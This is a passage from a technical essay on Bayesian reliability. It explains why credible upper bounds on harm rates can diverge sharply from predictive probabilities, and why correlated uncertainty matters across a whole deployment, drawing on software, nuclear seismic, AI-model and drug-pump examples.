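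A few failures among the successes can help because they rule out perfect correlation, under which the tests in a run either all succeed or all fail. Confidence can then approach certainty if the prior beliefs are strong enough, although this takes far more tests. It is more practical to find evidence of independence before testing begins, for instance by drawing test cases at random from realistic conditions, resetting the system between them, and checking that the tests can detect a failure when one occurs.

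Correlation between results can also make the predictive probability differ from the mean harm rate. In the two-unknown model, the chance of failure immediately after a success is (1 − λ)x / (1 − x), which is close to zero when λ is close to 1, even if x is large. A system on a long harmless run may therefore be very unlikely to fail on the next demand but still have a high long-run failure rate. For a customer who starts using the system in new conditions, the relevant predictive probability is the posterior mean of x.

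## How far apart the two numbers can be

After a run of tests with no harm, the 95% bound was about three times the predictive probability with a uniform prior, and about a third of it with the Beta(0.01, 1) prior. Two inequalities show how far apart the two numbers can be for any posterior. The 95% bound is never more than 20 times the predictive probability, but the predictive probability can be millions of times the bound.

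### The largest bound for a given mean

Write m for the posterior mean, which is the predictive probability. The first limit comes from Markov's inequality, a standard result about quantities that cannot be negative. The cases in which θ is at least v contribute at least v × P(θ ≥ v) to the mean, and the other cases cannot subtract anything. So

m ≥ v × P(θ ≥ v)

Now take any positive v below the credible bound u. By the definition of u, θ must exceed v with probability greater than 1 − q. It follows that m is greater than v(1 − q), or equivalently that v is less than m / (1 − q). This holds for every v below u, however close, and therefore

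u ≤ m / (1 − q)

A 95% bound is at most 20 times the mean, a 99% bound at most 100 times, and a 99.9% bound at most 1,000 times.

Suppose θ has a 6% chance of being 0.001 and is otherwise zero. The mean is 0.00006. Because θ has only a 94% chance of being zero, the 95% upper bound is 0.001, about 17 times the mean. Lowering the 6% to 5.1% raises the ratio to 19.6. At exactly 5% the bound drops to zero, so the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 20 but never reach it.

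The inequality also gives a minimum for the predictive probability when only the upper bound is known. If the 95% bound is 0.001, the predictive probability is at least 0.00005.

### The largest mean for a given bound

At most 1 − q of the probability lies above u, and no rate can exceed 1. The mean is therefore largest when all the probability allowed above u is at 1 and the rest is at u:

m ≤ u + (1 − q)(1 − u)

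With a 95% bound of one in a billion, the right-hand side is almost exactly 0.05. A posterior that puts 95% probability on a harm rate of one in a billion and 5% on certain harm reaches this limit. Its predictive probability of harm is one in twenty, even though its bound would meet the most demanding aviation standard.

The gap can be huge even if no possible value of θ makes harm certain. Suppose there is a 4% chance that θ is 0.1 and a 96% chance that it is one in a billion. The mean is 0.004 and the 95% bound is one in a billion, so the mean is four million times the bound. If new evidence raises the 4% to 6%, the mean rises by half, to 0.006, while the bound jumps to 0.1, a hundred million times its old value. An assessor who keeps the 4% but reports a 97% bound instead of a 95% bound gets the same jump without new evidence.

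Together, the two inequalities give the range of predictive probabilities that are compatible with a bound. For a bound of 0.001 the range depends heavily on the credible level:

| Level of the bound | Lowest predictive probability | Highest predictive probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.00005 | 0.051 |
| 99% | 0.00001 | 0.011 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.0020 |

The last column is mostly 1 − q, the probability that the harm rate exceeds the bound. A small bound guarantees a small predictive probability only if 1 − q is about as small as the bound.

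### From a confident claim to a predictive probability

Engineers have used the second inequality in safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who will say only that a protection system's probability of failure on demand is below y, with confidence 1 − x. The worst-case predictive probability of failure is then x + y − xy, which is the formula above with x for 1 − q and y for u.

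Suppose the wider safety case needs a predictive probability of 0.001. An expert who claims the rate is below 0.0001, ten times better than the target, needs to be 99.91% confident. The tenfold margin hardly relaxes the requirement, because even a claimed rate of exactly zero would require 99.9% confidence. Both the claimed rate and the expert's doubt about it have to be smaller than the target. For a target of one in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever claim this or be believed if they did.

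People have made this step informally, without checking how much confidence it needs. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. At one stage, the assessors seem to have reasoned that because they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true figure. If "reasonably confident" meant 95%, the worst-case predictive probability was about 0.05, fifty times the figure they proposed to use.

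That worst case assumes that if the expert is wrong, the system fails every time. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, that the expert is wrong by at most a factor of 100, but warn that it is harder to defend. If the rate certainly does not exceed 0.01, then 0.01 replaces the 1 in the inequality, and the confidence needed for the tenfold-better claim falls from 99.91% to about 91%.

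Testing is a more defensible way to get the same reduction, because a few successes are enough to rule out very high rates. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that the rate is at most 0.0005. Before any tests, the worst-case predictive probability is 0.0105, nearly all of it from the 1% of doubt. After 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.00057.

### Lognormal uncertainty

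Posteriors with all their probability on two values are useful for proofs, but engineers more often describe an unknown failure rate with a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution, which suits someone who is unsure of a rate by factors of ten. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of θ. Then

median = exp(μ)

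mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

95% bound = exp(μ + 1.645σ)

Dividing the third by the second gives

bound / mean = exp(1.645σ − σ²/2)

The exponent is largest when σ is 1.645, where the ratio is 3.87. However uncertain the assessor is, a lognormal 95% bound never exceeds 3.9 times the mean. The exponent returns to zero when σ is 3.29, and for any wider distribution the mean is above the bound. (A lognormal distribution puts some probability on impossible rates above 1, but for rare harms and moderate σ the amount is negligible.)

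| σ | 95% bound ÷ median | 95% bound ÷ mean | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 60th |
| 1 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 69th |
| 1.645 | 15 | 3.9 | 79th |
| 2 | 27 | 3.6 | 84th |
| 3 | 139 | 1.5 | 93rd |
| 3.29 | 224 | 1.0 | 95th |
| 4 | 720 | 0.24 | 98th |

Risk analysts call the second column the error factor, and they often choose it by judgement. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in the NASA guide *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, show that the effect of changing it depends on whether the analyst holds the mean or the median fixed. In their example, a contractor reports 50 failures per million hours for a component. If the analyst treats 50 as the mean, raising the error factor from 3 to 9 raises the 95th percentile from 120 to 184 and lowers the median from 40 to 20. If the analyst treats 50 as the median, the same increase raises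 the 95th percentile from 150 to 450 and the mean from 62 to 122.

Britton and colleagues recommend holding the median fixed, because holding the mean fixed shifts most of the probability towards lower failure rates. The formula shows that the effect can be stranger than in their example. With the mean fixed at 50, widening the distribution beyond an error factor of 15 makes the 95% bound fall, so an engineer who was less certain of the failure rate would report a smaller upper bound. At an error factor of 224, the bound is back down to 50.

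Spreads this wide occur in practice. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to judge the failure probability of a safety function after a presentation and a chance to ask for more information. Three doubted the system and gave very high rates. The other nine were about 90% confident that the rate was below 0.01, yet the mean of their stated beliefs was about 0.01. In a lognormal distribution, the mean coincides with the 90% bound when σ is about 2.6.

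### Earthquake risk at nuclear plants

Seismic studies of nuclear reactors produce some of the widest posteriors in engineering. Analysts combine a site's hazard curves with estimates of how much shaking each component can withstand to get a distribution over the annual frequency of core damage. Ellingwood (1994), in *Validation of Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments of Nuclear Power Plants*, recalculated this distribution for American plants, including Limerick.

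For Limerick, the 5th percentile was 0.027 core-damage events per million years and the 95th percentile was 24, nearly 900 times as high. The median was 0.72 and the mean was 5.0, seven times the median. The 95% bound, which is the 95th percentile, was 4.8 times the mean. That ratio is too large for any lognormal distribution, so the usual description of these results as lognormal is only approximate. The calculation combined only six hazard curves with 20 sets of component strengths, so the posterior is lumpy.

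The most pessimistic of the six curves came from the decollement model, a theory of the region's geology that the original analysts weighted at 10%. Ellingwood tried larger weights. The figures are in events per million years.

| Weight on the decollement model | Median | Mean | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 5.0 | 24 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 8.5 | 27 |
| 100% | 19 | 18 | 28 |

Raising belief in the worst theory from 10% to 100% more than triples the mean but raises the bound by only a sixth. The bound probably changes so little because the theory accounted for much of the top of the distribution even at a weight of 10%, which put the bound close to the rates the theory predicts. The theory also contributed over a third of the original mean, since 10% of 18 is 1.8 out of 5.0.

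Uncertainty about the strength of components mattered less, but when Ellingwood removed it and kept the median strengths the same, the mean still fell from 5.0 to 1.9 and the bound from 24 to 9.2. This is a real example of the NASA guide's point that widening the uncertainty around a fixed median raises the average risk.

At Millstone 3 in Connecticut, Ellingwood replaced one team's hazard curves with another's and kept the same plant model. The mean estimate of the rate rose from 7.9 to 86 per million years, and the 95% upper bound rose from 19 to 290. The median with the second team's curves was 29, so under those curves the rate was more likely than not to be above the first analysis's 95% bound of 19.

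Two large studies of American reactor sites in the late 1980s and early 1990s, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other by the Electric Power Research Institute, disagreed in a similar way. According to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, Cornell found in 1992 that the studies' median hazard curves were broadly similar, but that Livermore's wider range of uncertainty gave it much higher means. However, in a review from National Academies Press, Livermore's median is well above the other study's at two of the three sites plotted. The two studies still ranked the sites in roughly the same order.

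The mean also moves to a higher percentile as the event gets rarer. Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland*, plot the curves for a Finnish nuclear site. For shaking with a frequency of one in 100,000 years, the mean curve is closer to the median than to the 84th percentile. At one in 10 million years, it is closer to the 84th percentile, and it gets closer still for rarer shaking.

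The shape of the hazard curve explains this better than greater disagreement among experts about rarer earthquakes. Across thirty site studies, Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found that uncertainty about the strength of shaking was roughly constant from frequent to very rare events. On logarithmic scales, σ for the frequency is approximately σ for the strength multiplied by the slope of the curve, and hazard curves usually steepen towards rare, violent shaking. Elaborate site studies have a σ of about 0.5 for strength. With the slopes of 2.3 to 4.4 that Ellingwood gives for nuclear plants, σ for the frequency would be between 1.15 and 2.2, which puts the mean between the 72nd and the 86th percentile.

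### The chance that the whole analysis is wrong

The Millstone analysts had a distribution for everything they thought they were unsure of, and their 95% bound still fell below another team's median. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general account of this problem. An expert who calculates a probability has really calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. The argument may fail because of a flawed theory, a flawed model or a slip in the arithmetic. The full predictive probability is

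P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis gives a predictive probability of one in a billion, and its posterior has the shape that follows a clean test record, so the 95% bound is three in a billion. If there is also a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed and the rate is really one in 1,000, the predictive probability rises to about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. The 95% bound rises only from 3.0 to 3.2 in a billion, because the case where the analysis is sound holds 99% of the posterior probability and the bound has to cover only 95%. Refining the calculated figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would still leave the predictive probability at about one in 100,000.

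Ord and colleagues apply the argument to fears that the Large Hadron Collider might cause a catastrophe, and conclude that the risks are larger than the official estimates. How much larger depends on P(harm | flawed), which is very hard to estimate. A mistake in a safety argument is not evidence that the machine is dangerous, and physicists may have other grounds for thinking it safe. If the risk given a flawed safety argument were also one in a billion, the correction would be zero. Their argument is stronger as a limit on what one calculation can establish. However small the calculated number, the predictive probability of harm cannot be lower than the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is.

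The same correction applies to ordinary testing. Bishop and colleagues note that 4,602 demands without failure support 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.001. This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that the test cases represent real use. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that one of these assumptions is false, and that the rate would then be 0.1. With a uniform prior for the rate if the assumptions hold, the numbers change as follows:

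| | Assumptions certain | 2% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% bound | 0.00015 | 0.00016 |
| 90% bound | 0.00050 | 0.00054 |
| 95% bound | 0.00065 | 0.00076 |
| 97% bound | 0.00076 | 0.0010 |
| 99% bound | 0.0010 | 0.10 |
| 99.9% bound | 0.0015 | 0.10 |
| Predictive probability | 0.00022 | 0.0022 |

The doubt makes the predictive probability ten times larger and the 99% bound a hundred times larger, but it raises the 95% bound by only about a sixth. Whether a reported bound reveals the problem therefore depends on its credible level. More tests of the same kind would not remove the doubt, because a checker that misses failures would miss them in the new tests too.

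### Finding the part of the posterior that supplies the mean

An assessor can detect these situations by plotting the bound against the level q. For a clean test record with no doubt about the assumptions, the curve rises smoothly. With the 2% doubt, the curve looks nearly the same up to 97% and then jumps at 98%. If the curve jumps or climbs steeply just above the reported level, a slightly higher level would have given a much higher bound.

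The plot also contains the mean. Each thin slice of probability contributes its width multiplied by its rate, so the mean is the area under the curve:

m = ∫₀¹ u(q) dq

The area to the right of 0.95 is the part of the predictive probability that comes from the top 5% of the posterior. In the test example, it is 20% of the total when the assumptions are certain and 92% with the 2% doubt about them. For a lognormal posterior with σ = 2, close to the spread that Ellingwood reports for Limerick, it is 64%. The areas are correct only on a linear vertical axis, but a logarithmic axis makes the jumps easier to see, so it is worth drawing both versions.

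Many assessors have a list of simulated values of θ instead of a formula. They can sort the list, add up the highest 5% and divide by the sum of all the values. This works only if the simulation has produced the rare values that matter. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.1% will be missing from a run of 1,000 independent draws about 37% of the time, and both the plot and the estimated mean will then look reassuring. It is safer to calculate the contribution of each known hypothesis directly by multiplying its probability by its average rate. In the test example, the possibility of bad tests contributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of the 0.0022 total, so checking whether the tests are sound would reduce uncertainty about the risk more than running another thousand demands.

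## From a single use to a whole deployment

The predictive probability and the credible bound both describe the risk of harm on each use. A company about to release a product also wants to know about all its uses together, such as the chance that a million uses pass without harm, or how many people the product is likely to hurt. Treating the predictive probability as the true rate for all million uses gives the right expected number of harms, but it can make harm look nearly certain when the chance of at least one harm is only 1%.

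### One unknown rate behind every use

Software is a good example of why all uses of a product share a harm rate. As Littlewood explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), a program with a design fault fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the fault, until someone fixes the fault. Nobody can predict when such an input will next arrive. If inputs arrive independently from a stable mix, θ is the fraction of inputs that trigger a harmful fault, and earlier uses don't affect whether the next one does harm.

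The assessor doesn't know θ, however, so for them a harm on one use is evidence that θ is high, and this makes harm on the next use more probable. Write E for the average over the posterior. The chance that two particular uses both do harm is then

P(both do harm) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The probability that two uses both do harm is the square of the mean of the harm rate θ, plus the variance of θ. The variance is added because harms that are independent given θ are correlated for an assessor who is unsure of θ. An assessor with even odds on rates of 0.001 and 0.003 raises the chance of harm on the next use from 0.002 to 0.0025 after seeing one harm. For system C, which has a 1% chance of a defect that always does harm and is otherwise harmless, seeing one harm raises the chance of harm on the next use from 1% to 100%.

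The rate is shared only while the product and its mix of uses stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars that use the same roads in autumn and winter, and then in spring and summer. The frequency of dangerous situations differs between the two periods, so the framework treats the failure probability in each as a separate unknown. It then uses the assessor's confidence that the new probability is no higher than the old one.

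### The chance of at least one harm

If θ were known, the chance that m uses were all harmless would be (1 − θ)ᵐ. The assessor averages this over the posterior and subtracts the result from one:

P(at least one harm in m uses) = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ᵐ]

The tempting shortcut is to average first and calculate 1 − (1 − E[θ])ᵐ. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, shows which way this errs. Plotted against θ, (1 − θ)ᵐ falls steeply and then flattens out. For a curve of this shape, the average height at several points is never below the height at the average point. So

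E[(1 − θ)ᵐ] ≥ (1 − E[θ])ᵐ

and the shortcut never understates the chance of harm. It is exact for a single use or a known rate.

Take the product that has passed 10,000 harmless tests, with a uniform prior, and suppose customers are about to use it another 10,000 times. After n harmless tests, the average works out as

P(no harm in the next m uses) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

which gives 10,001/20,001. The chance of at least one harm is therefore 50%. With the posterior mean in place of θ, the answer is 63%. With the 95% bound of 0.0003 in place of θ, it is 95%, as the rule of three implies.

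The shortcut treats 10,000 uses of one product as if they were uses of 10,000 unrelated products. The 63% would be correct if 10,000 companies had each made their own product, all with the same test record but with unrelated harm rates, and each customer used a different one. The chance that every use was harmless would then be exactly (1 − E[θ])¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The even odds in the example hold for a record of any length. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an assessor with no prior knowledge who sees software run for some period without failure should give it a 50:50 chance of surviving another period as long. Engineers would need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have even odds of another billion hours without failure. Civil aviation sets requirements at this level. A rate of one catastrophic failure per billion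 hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

With a uniform prior, a 90% chance of no harm requires about nine times as many harmless tests as there will be uses, and a 99% chance requires 99 times as many. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, the 4,602 harmless demands that were enough for a 99% chance of no harm over the next 46 demands also support a 90% chance over the next 500 and an 82% chance over the next 1,000. Their conservative assessor, with a cut-off at one in 10,000, needs 49,322 harmless demands to support the same claim for 500 demands and 51,882 for 1,000.

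### A possible defect and a million uses

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of having a defect that causes harm once in every 1,000 uses, and is harmless without it. The predictive probability of harm in a single use is 0.00001. Over a million uses, harm is practically certain if the defect exists and impossible otherwise. The chance of any harm is therefore 1%, whereas the shortcut gives 99.995%.

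| Uses | Chance of any harm | Chance using the mean | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 99.995% | 10 |

The expected number of harms is m × E[θ] on either calculation, because expected values add whether or not the uses are correlated. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this rule for language models, multiplying the volume of queries by an estimated failure probability. The expected number is a long-run average over many such products, and the actual number for any one product may be far from it. Here the expected number is ten, but the actual number will be either zero or about 1,000.

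The shortcut also understates the chance of many harms. If every use carried an independent risk of 0.00001, the chance of 30 or more harms in a million uses would be less than one in a million, but the real chance is 1%. The error is milder for the product that passed 10,000 tests. One harm is expected in its next 10,000 uses. The chance of ten or more is about one in 1,000, but the shortcut gives about one in nine million.

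A credible bound does no better as a stand-in for the true rate. The 95% bound for the possible defect is zero, which would mean no harm at all, and the 99.5% bound is 0.001, which would mean about 1,000 harms for certain. A bound does support a guarantee if the assessor keeps the leftover probability in the calculation. Since θ is at most u with probability at least q,

P(no harm in m uses) ≥ q × (1 − u)ᵐ

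For the possible defect, the 95% bound then guarantees that the chance of any harm is at most 5%, which is true.

*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) shows how misleading it is to multiply a bound by the number of exposures. Flight testing might show that a critical system fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, treating that bound as the actual rate would predict about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents, from all causes.

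### When more uncertainty means better odds

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, studied systems whose first failure would be a catastrophe, so that the chance of no failure at all is what matters. They proved that treating the mean as the true rate gives the lowest chance of survival that any distribution with that mean allows. The highest comes from a system that either never fails or always fails. Together the two results give

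(1 − E[θ])ᵐ ≤ P(no harm in m uses) ≤ 1 − E[θ]

The limits can be far apart. In one of the paper's examples, a system with a failure rate known almost exactly to be one in 10,000 has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. Another system has a mean failure rate of one in 100 but is almost certainly either perfect or useless, and its chance of surviving the same number of demands is close to 99%. Its mean failure rate is a hundred times higher, yet it is nearly ten times less likely to fail during the 1,000 demands. A smaller mean guarantees better survival only while the number of uses is less than roughly the ratio of the two means. For failures per hour, the lower limit has the same form, but there is no useful upper limit because a tiny probability of an enormous rate can account for the whole mean.

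They also proved, more generally, that moving two separate portions of the probability over θ apart while keeping the mean the same always raises the chance of surviving more than one use. For example, a rate known to be 0.002 gives a 14% chance of 1,000 harmless uses. Even odds on 0.001 and 0.003 give 21%, and even odds on zero and 0.004 give 51%. Two distributions can have the same mean and variance but different chances of survival, so variance alone is not a reliable guide.

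This means that some habits engineers think of as cautious have the opposite effect. Strigini and Wright quote a US handbook for nuclear risk analysts that recommends widening a distribution "to be conservative". If the mean stays fixed, widening it in their sense makes the predicted chance of survival more optimistic. Likewise, an expert who is right about the mean but overconfident about the rate errs on the safe side by underestimating the chance of survival.

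The theorem requires the mean to stay fixed, and in practice it often doesn't. An analyst who becomes less sure of a rate may keep the median fixed, as the NASA guide recommends, and the mean then rises. Doubts about whether the tests were sound usually add more probability to high rates than to very low ones. So developers can't use the theorem to defend their ignorance unless they have grounds for thinking that the mean hasn't changed. Even if it hasn't, a higher chance of no harm has to come with a higher chance of several harms.

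### Systems with several components

The guarantee can fail when an analyst puts the mean failure rates of several components into a formula for the whole system. Strigini and Wright show that the practice is safe if only one component's rate is uncertain and improving that component never makes the system worse. It is also safe for a series system, which fails if any component fails, provided that the components fail independently and that learning about one tells the analyst nothing about the others. If learning about one does tell the analyst something about the others, the result for a series system can be too high or too low.

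The shortcut of treating mean failure rates as the true rates can understate the risk for backup systems. Suppose two channels protect a plant, and harm occurs only if both fail on the same demand. There is a 1% chance that both channels have a failure rate of 0.1 and fail independently at that rate; otherwise, neither ever fails. Each channel's mean failure rate is 0.001, and multiplying the means gives one joint failure in a million demands, or a 0.1% chance of harm over 1,000 demands. The correct chance is 1%, ten times higher, because if one channel has the high failure rate, so does the other. Strigini and Wright found that the shortcut is guaranteed to be pessimistic for such a pair only if the assessor is certain that the pair's chance of survival is below a threshold that never exceeds about 61%, but hardly anyone would install a safety system that poor.

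Averaging the failure rate of the whole system avoids this problem. In the example, the mean failure rate of the pair as a whole is 0.0001, which gives a 9.5% chance of harm. This is again too high, as the theorem for a single rate implies.

### Dilemmas for licensing

Strigini and Wright point out that a requirement of at most one failure in 100,000 demands could apply to the mean failure rate, or could mean that the rate probably doesn't exceed that limit. On either reading, if two systems meet the requirement, the one with the smaller margin can be less likely to have an accident.

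Suppose one system has a known failure rate of one in 200,000 demands. Another has a 0.09% chance of containing a defect that makes it fail once in 100 demands, and otherwise never fails. The second system's mean failure rate is 0.000009 per demand, so it only just meets a limit of 0.00001 on the mean, and there is a 0.09% chance that its true rate exceeds that limit. The chance of completing 100,000 demands without a failure is 61% for the first system and 99.9% for the second. But if the second system did fail, investigators would discover that the regulator had approved a system with a failure rate a thousand times the limit. Strigini and Wright argue that fear of such blame gives developers and regulators a reason to choose the narrower distribution even when it makes an accident more likely.

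Strigini and Wright apply the point, speculatively, to the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a design fault that was certain to destroy it on its first launch. Critics blamed the project's managers for skipping basic checks. The managers would have had a defence if every alternative within the budget had replaced that fault with several less probable ones and left the average risk the same. Strigini and Wright concede that project managers rarely have the information to make such a judgement.

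They don't treat every refusal of a broad distribution as a mistake, because the distribution for a new design may express little more than a feeling that surprises are possible, and cheap tests might resolve the uncertainty. But their own experiments suggest that intuition about such choices is unreliable. Lay people choosing between games of chance, or between medicines with different risks of side effects, responded sensibly to the average risk but often preferred the narrower spread, even when it gave them a lower chance of winning.

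### What harmless operation changes

Further harmless uses lower the predictive probability whenever θ is uncertain, but how much depends on the shape of the posterior. The table compares the product that passed 10,000 tests with the product that may have a defect. Rates are per million uses.

| Further harmless uses | Tested product: mean | Tested product: 95% bound | Possible defect: mean | Possible defect: 99.5% bound |
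|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 272 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 150 | 0.0005 | 0 |

After 10,000 more harmless uses, the predictive harm probability and the credible upper bound for the tested product both halve, but the chance of harm in the following million uses falls only from 99% to 98%. For the product with the possible defect, that chance falls from 1% to about one in two million. Its 99.5% bound drops to zero after 698 harmless uses, when the probability of the defect falls below 0.5%. Its 95% bound is zero from the start, so it doesn't change as the risk falls.

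If the next use of the tested product does harm, its predictive probability of harm roughly doubles. A single harm from the other product proves that the defect exists and raises that product's predictive probability a hundredfold.

Over a very long deployment, the chance of no harm approaches the probability that θ is exactly zero, whatever the mean is. A uniform prior gives no probability to zero, so under it harm is eventually certain. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good development practices are better evidence that software has no faults than that it has some particular small failure rate. They also argue that recognising this would help with long-lived systems. Strigini and Wright find a fault-free design plausible for very simple software, though they acknowledge that many engineers don't believe such claims.

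Developers can also release a product gradually. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose extending the use of self-driving cars as their safe record grows, while keeping the risk acceptable along the way. But low risks at each step can add up. Suppose the maker of the tested product allows a 10% chance of harm at each step. With a uniform prior, each step can lengthen the record by about a ninth, so it takes 44 steps to get from 10,000 harmless uses to a million. The chance of completing them all without harm is about 1%, the same as if the maker had released the product all at once. Releasing in steps still helps because the maker can stop after the first harm.

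Stopping use after each harm to fix the cause can greatly reduce the number of harms. In Bishop's model, operators ground the whole fleet after each failure and try to fix the fault. If each attempt works with probability p, a single fault causes 1/p failures on average, however high its failure rate. For the possible defect, a repair that always works reduces the expected harms in a million uses from ten to 0.01, and one that works a tenth of the time reduces them to about 0.1. The chance of at least one harm stays at 1%. In Bishop's avionics example, the limit on expected failures rises from 10 to 21 if the fleet keeps flying during a three-month repair. Bishop acknowledges that early users may face a higher risk than later ones.

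### Many copies of one AI system

Copies of an AI model normally run the same trained weights, so a defect in one copy is present in all of them. Running more copies adds exposures but does not average out the uncertainty about whether the defect exists. The copies are therefore much more like the product with a possible defect than like a million human workers with unrelated weaknesses.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) contrasts evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployments that process billions a day. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a defect that causes harm once in a million queries. A test of 1,000 typical queries would detect the defect, if it exists, only about 0.1% of the time, so a test that finds no harm barely lowers the 1%. On a day with a billion queries, there is about a 1% chance of roughly 1,000 harms from this defect and a 99%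 chance of none. If the harms take a day to discover, the developer can't stop the deployment after the first one.

Copies may have different instructions, tools and users, so their harm rates can differ even when the weights are the same. Most widely used models also cause some harm for reasons unrelated to a hidden defect. The chance of at least one harm in a billion queries is then close to 100% with or without the defect, so the defect noticeably changes only the chance of very many harms.

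## Which number a decision should rest on

A decision-maker who wants the best expected result needs only the predictive probability if the system will be used once, the stakes are fixed, and there is no chance to learn more beforehand. The spread of the posterior starts to matter when the decision-maker can run more tests or withdraw the system, or when losses grow faster than the number of harms. Even then, an upper bound is a poor way to choose between systems, though it can be a good way to make developers produce evidence.

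### One use with fixed stakes

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two drug pumps. Pump A is known to give a harmful overdose on one use in 10,000. Pump B has a 1% chance of a design fault that causes an overdose on one use in 100, and without the fault it never does harm.

| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 95% bound | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 99.5% bound | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

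B looks perfectly safe on the 95% bound and a hundred times worse than A on the 99.5% bound.

In expected utility theory, a decision-maker gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. If the harm rate were known to be θ, the expected utility of one use would be (1 − θ) × u(safe) + θ × u(harm). Averaging this over the posterior gives

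(1 − E[θ]) × u(safe) + E[θ] × u(harm)

Only the posterior mean appears in the calculation, so the pumps tie. This holds even for a very risk-averse hospital, because both pumps offer the same two outcomes with the same probabilities.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reaches this result by treating uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive number", the number a person would use as their probability if they knew it. Consistency then requires them to use the mean of that number for a single event, rather than the median, which some people had suggested.

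Pricing insurance by the median or the 99.5% bound leads to bad trades. Suppose a contract pays $1 million if the next use of pump B does harm. The median harm rate for pump B is zero, so someone who used the median would sell the contract for one cent, even though they expect to pay out $100 on average. Someone who used the 99.5% bound would pay up to $10,000 for the same contract.

### What a thousand tests are worth

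The mean of θ is no longer enough to calculate the probability of harm when there is more than one use. Howard shows that the probability of r harms in n exchangeable uses depends on the first n moments of θ, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ. The chance of harm on both of two uses is the average of θ², which is one in 100 million for pump A and one in a million for pump B.

Now suppose the hospital can test the pumps on a bench, with water and no patient. If B passes 1,000 tests without an overdose, the probability that it has the fault is

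0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 0.00000044

Its predictive probability of harm falls from one in 10,000 to about four in a billion. Pump A's stays at one in 10,000 however the tests turn out, because its rate was already known.

This can decide the purchase. Suppose each use of a pump saves $50 of a nurse's time, and an overdose costs $1 million. Without tests, the expected cost of harm is $100 per use for either pump, so the hospital should buy neither. Tests can't change that for A. B has a 99% chance of passing, which would make each use worth almost the full $50, and the hospital won't buy it if it fails. Testing B before deciding is therefore worth about $49.50 per planned use, minus the cost of the tests.

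In decision analysis, the value of clairvoyance is the most a person should pay for a perfectly reliable answer. For one use of pump B, learning whether the pump has the fault is worth $49.50. Learning whether that use will do harm is worth slightly more, $49.995, because the hospital could then go ahead on all but one occasion in 10,000. Howard proves that knowing the event is always worth at least as much as knowing the definitive number.

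Official guidance often urges analysts to show their uncertainty about probabilities. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) objects that doing so often has no value of information. That is true for a single untested use, where the spread could not change the hospital's choice, but not for the hospital with a test bench, which needs the spread to see that pump B is worth testing and pump A is not.

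### Withdrawal and mass harm

The option to withdraw a pump also favours B. Suppose each use now saves $150, so that both pumps are worth using without tests. Each pump then has an expected net value of $50 million over a million uses if the hospital never withdraws it.

If the hospital withdraws B after its first overdose, the fault causes one overdose instead of about 10,000, and B's expected value rises to about $148 million. If each overdose were detected only after another 100,000 uses, it would still be about $139 million. Pump A's value stays at $50 million, because the hospital learns nothing new from an overdose and would only lose the pump's future savings by withdrawing it.

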